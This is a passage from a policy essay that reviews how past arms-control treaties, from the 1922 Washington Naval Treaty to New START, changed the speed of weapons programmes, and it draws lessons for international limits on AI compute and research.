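But a country that relies on sabotage has to know when to act, and automated research on existing chips might give little warning. It could wait until the rival already has its advantage, or attack a nuclear power over what may have been ordinary commercial work. The threat of sabotage also does not clearly apply when two countries advance quickly side by side, because neither is pulling decisively ahead. An attack may not delay the rival for long either, because the rival's researchers would still know their methods and could resume work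 wherever they had enough chips.

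## What arms-control agreements did to the speed of earlier weapons programmes

Most plans for restraining AI borrow from arms control, whether they rely on inspectors or threats. Governments have limited one another's weapons by agreement for over a century, and the record shows how those limits affected the pace of weapons development.

To compare these cases with AI, we use "level" to mean the number of weapons of a given kind that a country has, and "speed" to mean the number it adds each year.

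| Agreement | What it limited | Where the effort went | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Battleships and aircraft carriers | Cruisers | Battleships: level fell, speed near zero for years. Cruisers: speed rose |
| Hotline, 1963 | Nothing | – | Neither level nor speed |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | Underground tests | The place of the tests, but not their yearly number |
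| SALT I, 1972 | Missile launchers | Warheads per missile | Launchers: speed near zero. Warheads: level kept rising |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Defences against long-range missiles | Research on other defences | Level stayed very low |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | All biological weapons | A secret Soviet programme | Soviet speed rose |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Land-based missiles of medium range | Missiles on ships and aircraft | Level fell to zero |
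| New START, 2010 | Deployed long-range warheads and launchers | Stored warheads and new models | American level fell, Russian level hardly changed |

### Battleships and cruisers

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were competing to build bigger battleships. The Washington treaty allowed the Americans and the British 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The five countries had to scrap more than 1.6 million tons of old and new ships, according to Admiralty Trilogy's *Washington Naval Treaty of 1922*. American shipyards did not start another battleship until 1937.

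The treaty probably caused much of this restraint. President Warren Harding had wanted to finish the existing American building plan during his first hundred days in office, The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* reports. (Congress might still have refused to pay for it.)

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains that battleships suited a treaty because they were enormous, took years to build and usually stood in the open, so governments could count them from spies' and newspapers' reports without needing inspectors. The same governments also discussed limits on aircraft but gave up because factories that made commercial planes could quickly switch to bombers.

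Navies put their effort into cruisers because the Washington Naval Treaty limited the size of each one, to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but not their number, as Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty* notes. An encyclopedia article, also titled *Washington Naval Treaty*, says that no navy was willing to build a cruiser smaller than this maximum, and that a building competition followed. The three largest navies did not limit their cruiser fleets until they met in London in 1930. A cap on the size of single AI training runs would leave a similar gap, since developers could make any number of runs just below it.

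The treaty may even have sped up the development of a more important weapon, the aircraft carrier, because it let navies convert unfinished battleships and battlecruisers into carriers. Naval Gazing (2018) lists the American *Lexington* and *Saratoga* and the Japanese *Akagi* and *Kaga* among the conversions. *Akagi* and *Kaga* later took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor.

### Nuclear tests before and after 1963

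In June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link, the hotline. Its purpose was to make an accidental war less likely, and it may have done so, but it limited no weapons. The Soviet stockpile grew from about 4,000 warheads in 1963 to about 40,000 in 1986. The new US–China channel for AI incidents is the same kind of agreement.

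In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty. The Americans and the Soviets had discussed a complete ban but could not agree on the number of on-site inspections, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Testing and Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) Timeline*. They settled for a treaty that left underground tests legal. The table totals the three signatories' tests, using yearly figures from the Acronym Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945*.

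| Years | Tests | Average per year | Share underground |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1955–58 | 228 | 57 | 9% |
| 1959–60 (informal halt) | 0 | 0 | – |
| 1961–62 | 246 | 123 | 29% |
| 1963 (treaty signed in August) | 47 | 47 | 91% |
| 1964–71 | 474 | 59 | 100% |

The three countries carried out 474 tests in the eight years before 1963 and the same number in the eight years after. Other periods would give slightly different totals, but the treaty clearly did not slow testing overall. It did greatly reduce radioactive fallout, although France and China never signed and continued to test in the open air. The US State Department, which the Nuclear Museum quotes, says the treaty "did not have much practical effect on the development of nuclear weapons".

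The earlier halt is a better guide to what might happen after a pause in AI. The three governments stopped testing from November 1958 to September 1961. They had carried out 116 tests in 1958, twice as many as the year before, presumably in part to finish them before the halt. In 1962 they carried out 177. Over the four years that included the halt, they averaged 62 tests a year, more than in the previous four years. The halt therefore produced no net reduction in testing, probably because the laboratories kept designing weapons and had a backlog to test.

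In a later treaty, agreed in 1974, Washington and Moscow limited each test to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The cap hardly affected the number of tests. The two countries averaged about 47 a year in the five years to 1974 and about 44 in the next five. They also agreed to tolerate one or two accidental breaches a year, because a bomb can be stronger than its designers predicted, as the Nuclear Museum explains. The same tolerance might suit a limit on AI capability, which developers can't predict exactly either.

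The Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing in 1990 and the United States in 1992, with no comprehensive ban in force. Most countries signed one only in 1996, and it is still not in force because several key states, including the United States, have not ratified it.

### Launchers frozen, warheads multiplied

The SALT I agreement of 1972 froze American land-based missile launchers at 1,054 and Soviet ones at about 1,600 for five years, with separate ceilings for missiles on submarines. Negotiators had failed to agree on a similar freeze in 1964. According to Coe and Vaynman, the 1972 talks succeeded because each side could by then count the other's launchers by satellite.

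The freeze slowed the Soviet Union, which had been adding a couple of hundred launchers a year, but it required no change from the United States, which had added none since 1967.

Satellites could not see how many warheads were inside a missile, and SALT I did not limit them. The number of targets a country could hit was roughly

$$\text{targets} = \text{launchers} \times \text{warheads per launcher}$$

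In 1970 the United States had 1,710 launchers on land and in submarines, nearly all of which could each hit only one target. By about 1977 it had put three warheads on each of 550 land-based missiles and about ten on each of 496 submarine missiles. The same 1,710 launchers could then hit about 7,270 targets, more than four times as many. The Soviet Union did the same a few years later with even larger missiles.

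A cap on training compute has the same weakness, because it does not limit improvements in methods. The United States took about seven years to quadruple the number of targets it could hit. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, developers would need about 16 months to make an equal gain with the same compute.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, signed on the same day as SALT I, was stricter. It allowed each country 200 interceptors at two sites, and a 1974 amendment reduced this to 100 at one site. The United States ran its only site for a few months and closed it in 1976. The Soviet Union kept its site around Moscow.

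The usual reason for limiting defences is that they provoke the other side to build more missiles. Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that policymakers normally pursue several goals at once. In his account, the Nixon administration used the treaty to reduce weapons, stabilise the nuclear balance and gain an advantage over Moscow. This helps explain why a government might sign a limit on AI without sharing the other side's fear of it.

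It is less clear that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty slowed missile defence, because the technology was difficult and expensive anyway. Fifteen years after withdrawing in 2002, the United States had 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, fewer than the treaty had allowed.

### Missiles with inspectors, germs without

The INF Treaty of 1987 abolished US and Soviet land-based missiles with a range of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By mid-1991, the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 of them and the United States 846. Both countries kept similar missiles on ships and aircraft, which the treaty did not cover.

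These missiles moved around on trucks, so satellites were not enough to monitor them. The American negotiators first proposed inspections at any time and in any place. According to Coe and Vaynman, officials in Washington then concluded that they could not accept their own proposal, because Soviet inspectors would have learned about stealth aircraft and radar. The Americans instead asked for a permanent presence at one missile factory, where a sensor could detect whether a missile leaving the gate was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. About seven years passed between the first proposals and the signing.

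The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of developing a banned missile. Russia denied it.

The Biological Weapons Convention bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons but has no inspectors. The United States gave up its programme in 1969, three years before it signed. The Soviet Union signed too, then built a much larger secret programme behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

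Western governments learned of the programme's scale only when one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. This is discouraging for anyone who counts on whistleblowers to reveal secret AI research. If each of 10,000 employees had had a 1% chance of reporting the programme in a given year, about a hundred would have done so annually, but a police state can make that chance far smaller.

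*Our WMD treaties are working* is more favourable, counting the biological convention among the agreements that have curbed the worst weapons, though it grants that some have had more impact than others. The convention may well have discouraged countries that were unsure whether to start a programme, but it failed to restrain the country with the most ambitious plans.

### The end of New START

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and 700 deployed launchers (missiles and bombers) each. The United States removed 220 deployed launchers and 381 warheads, according to a 2024 edition of the Nuclear Notebook that Common Dreams (2024) republished. That left it with 662 launchers and 1,419 warheads. Russia began with 521 launchers and 1,537 warheads, already below both limits, and had 540 launchers and 1,549 warheads in 2022.

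Schneider (2026) complains in *No Extension of the New START Treaty?* that only the United States had to cut its nuclear forces. His claim fits the numbers, though a ceiling can still be useful if it stops the other side from expanding its arsenal later. Schneider also points out that the treaty did not limit the quality of weapons, and the United States and Russia both modernised their forces while it lasted.

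New START expired in February 2026. President Trump turned down President Vladimir Putin's offer to keep observing its main limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). There are no talks on a successor. For the first time since 1972, no agreement limits US and Russian long-range nuclear forces, as Knox had warned a month earlier in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits?* (2026).

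Knox thought the United States and Russia could add hundreds of weapons in weeks and double their deployed forces within a few years. They could do this because they had kept many of the warheads they took off missiles. *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the United States has about 3,700 warheads and has deployed about 1,770 of them. The other 1,900 or so are an overhang, much like the chips that could accumulate during a pause in AI development.

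The expired treaty never covered China, which is building more warheads. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that China has about 600. Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no timetable, and Putin said their declaration would not force countries to comply (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

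Lewis (2026), in *The 700 Club*, suggests a modest next step: the American, Russian and Chinese presidents would each promise to stay at or below 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The United States has about 659, Russia 540 and China 492, or 642 if China has loaded all its silos. No country would have to make cuts, and the totals could be checked by satellite. China could add about 200 launchers, or about 60 if the silos are full, before reaching the limit. The promise would therefore cap the number of launchers without slowing how fast a country adds them until it came close to 700. Lewis concedes that it would not limit warheads, but he wants it mainly to buy time for talks.

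### Whether treaties cause restraint

SALT I, the Biological Weapons Convention and the end of nuclear testing each involved at least one government that promised something it had already decided to do, so its later restraint is weak evidence that the treaty worked.

Political scientists have studied this problem most closely for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which nearly every country without nuclear weapons has promised not to get them. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* counts 13 statistical studies. Six found less proliferation among members, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

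In 2016, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to make a fairer comparison between countries inside and outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They estimated how likely each country was to join from its measured characteristics, then paired country-years (one country in one year) that looked alike except that only one of the countries had joined. The estimated chance that a country pursued nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65% outside the treaty and 1.14% inside it.

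A hypothetical example shows how much a hidden difference between members and non-members could distort the comparison. Suppose the treaty has no effect. A few determined governments have a 20% chance of pursuing the bomb in any year, and all others have a 1% chance. If determined governments make up 30% of non-members and 0.7% of members, the average chance is 6.7% for non-members and 1.1% for members, nearly the same as the published result.

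Matching is meant to remove such differences, but it can only use what researchers can observe, and a government that wants the bomb has good reason to hide its intentions. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that the hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse their finding. CSIS considers theirs the most credible statistical answer so far but doubts that statistics can settle the question. It seems likely that the treaty had some effect, though perhaps one much smaller than sixfold.

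Nobody could use this method on a US–China agreement on AI, which would have only two signatories and almost no comparable outsiders.

### Why most weapons have no treaty

Arms races cost both sides a great deal, yet governments rarely agree to stop them. A country can prove it is not cheating by letting in enough inspectors, but Coe and Vaynman argue that deals are rare because inspectors also see things that would help an enemy. A deal needs enough openness to reveal cheating but not so much that it endangers the country being inspected, and often no amount of openness meets both conditions.

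Their model gives a condition for a deal without inspectors. Let $p$ be the chance that secret arming succeeds in one period, and $q$ the chance that the other side notices if it hasn't yet succeeded. $S$ is what the deal saves both sides, $G$ is what the cheater gains from the new weapons, and $k$ is the cost of building them. Without the discounting of future payoffs, the deal can hold if

$$\left[\,p+q(1-p)\,\right]S \;\ge\; pG-k$$

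With $S=10$, $G=60$ and $k=1$, a programme with a 10% chance of success per period requires a 44% chance of detection, and one with a 15% chance of success requires a 76% chance. The numbers are invented, but they show the required chance of detection rising with the chance of success, which matters for AI because a hidden project could succeed quickly.

Coe and Vaynman tested the theory on government records from three periods: the years between the world wars, the Cold War, and the dispute over Iraq's weapons from 1990 to 2003. The arms races in these periods account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries. The theory fits the records of which weapons governments limited and whether they accepted inspectors.

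In Iraq, Saddam Hussein obstructed weapons inspectors although he had no banned weapons left, because their visits would have revealed how his bodyguards protected him. The United States took this as a sign that he was hiding weapons. The United States or China could make the same mistake if the other refused to let inspectors into its AI companies.

Coe and Vaynman use documents to judge whether officials thought inspections too dangerous, which is a weakness because officials who want a deal for other reasons may well decide that the danger is small. In the INF case, both governments changed their minds about the danger shortly before they signed. This was partly because inspection procedures had improved, but Mikhail Gorbachev's wish for an agreement may also have contributed.

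### How AI differs from the weapons in these treaties

Large AI data centres, like battleships, are few, expensive, slow to build and visible from space. AI methods are more like the warheads hidden inside a missile, but they spread more easily because engineers take them along when they change employers.

Another difference is that AI belongs to companies rather than governments. Giving up battleships saved governments money, and the 1922 treaty lists reducing "the burdens of competition in armament" among its aims (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922). A government that slows AI gives up tax revenue and growth, and its companies lose sales. Aircraft raised a similar problem in the 1920s, when British officials worried about "the narrow line between commercial and military aviation" and no agreement followed.

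Private ownership could also help. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be safer where civilian firms run the sites, the press is free and few military secrets are nearby. American AI companies meet some of these conditions, and Chinese ones meet fewer. But inspectors at an AI company would need to read code that is itself the valuable secret, whereas an inspector could count a cruiser's guns without being able to take the ship.

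Nuclear tests can be detected from a distance because they shake the ground, but no instrument can detect an AI experiment that way. After a researcher suggested that North Korea had held two small secret tests in 2010, scientists at Columbia University checked the seismic records and ruled out any ordinary underground explosion larger than one ton, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*. One ton is less than a ten-thousandth of the Hiroshima bomb's yield.

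Even nuclear tests are not always visible, because a country can muffle one by setting it off in a large cavity. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that American scientists imitated such a test with conventional explosives in autumn 2026 to get better at spotting the secret testing that Washington accuses China of. American and Chinese officials have met quietly about the accusation this year, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

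The largest difference from AI may be that a missile does not help to design the next missile. In earlier arms races, whatever a treaty left out grew as fast as engineers and factories could build it. If AI systems do the research, progress that a treaty leaves out also speeds up later progress. A gap like the one for cruisers, which negotiators took eight years to close, would then do much more harm, as would seven years of talks about inspections.

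### Treaties that limited research

Hardly any arms-control treaty has tried to limit research. The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development of weapons but leaves research on germs legal, because the same work produces vaccines. The ABM Treaty came closer by forbidding the United States and the Soviet Union to develop or test missile defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on land vehicles. It still allowed laboratory research, and in 1985 the Reagan administration announced a new reading that would also have allowed tests of space-based defences. Negotiators of an AI treaty would face the same argument over where research ends and development begins.

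Limits on nuclear tests are the nearest precedent because they restricted experiments, as a cap on the compute AI companies may use for experiments would. The partial ban of 1963 and the 1974 limit on the size of tests had little effect on how often countries tested. The complete stop to US testing after 1992 seems to have had a larger effect on design. The United States has put no entirely new warhead into service since then, although the end of the Cold War had also removed much of the reason for one.

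Nuclear research did not end either. American laboratories turned to supercomputers, which simulate explosions using data from more than a thousand earlier tests. AI researchers without enough compute for large experiments would likewise look for ways to learn more from small ones and from old results. Whether they would succeed depends on how far labour can replace compute, which is disputed. The nuclear laboratories maintained their existing weapons, which is much easier than developing better ones.

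### Whether the comparison helps

Some researchers find the nuclear record encouraging. Mauricio Baker, who studied it for lessons about AI in 2023, concluded that with enough preparation, checking compliance with an AI agreement would not have to be harder than what nuclear inspectors had already managed. He was thinking mainly of training that needs thousands of specialised chips, so his conclusion gets weaker as better methods reduce the number a dangerous project needs.

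Others reject the comparison because AI is not a weapon. The political scientist Michael Horowitz argued in 2018 that it has more in common with electricity or the combustion engine, which armies use but nobody could sensibly count or ban. This is a strong objection to limiting AI in general, but a weaker one to limiting frontier research, which a few companies carry out in very large buildings. Governments could restrict that research without restricting the use of existing models.

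A more general criticism is that arms control fails exactly when countries need it. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, thinks the United States and its rivals have opposite aims, since the United States wants to preserve the existing order and its rivals want to overturn it. On this view, China would sign a limit on AI only to gain from it. But the Soviet Union also wanted to change the existing order, and it destroyed more than twice as many missiles under the INF Treaty as the United States did. Rivals can share an interest in avoiding a particular danger. The harder task with AI is to find a limit that covers that danger and that both sides can check before the technology makes the limit obsolete.
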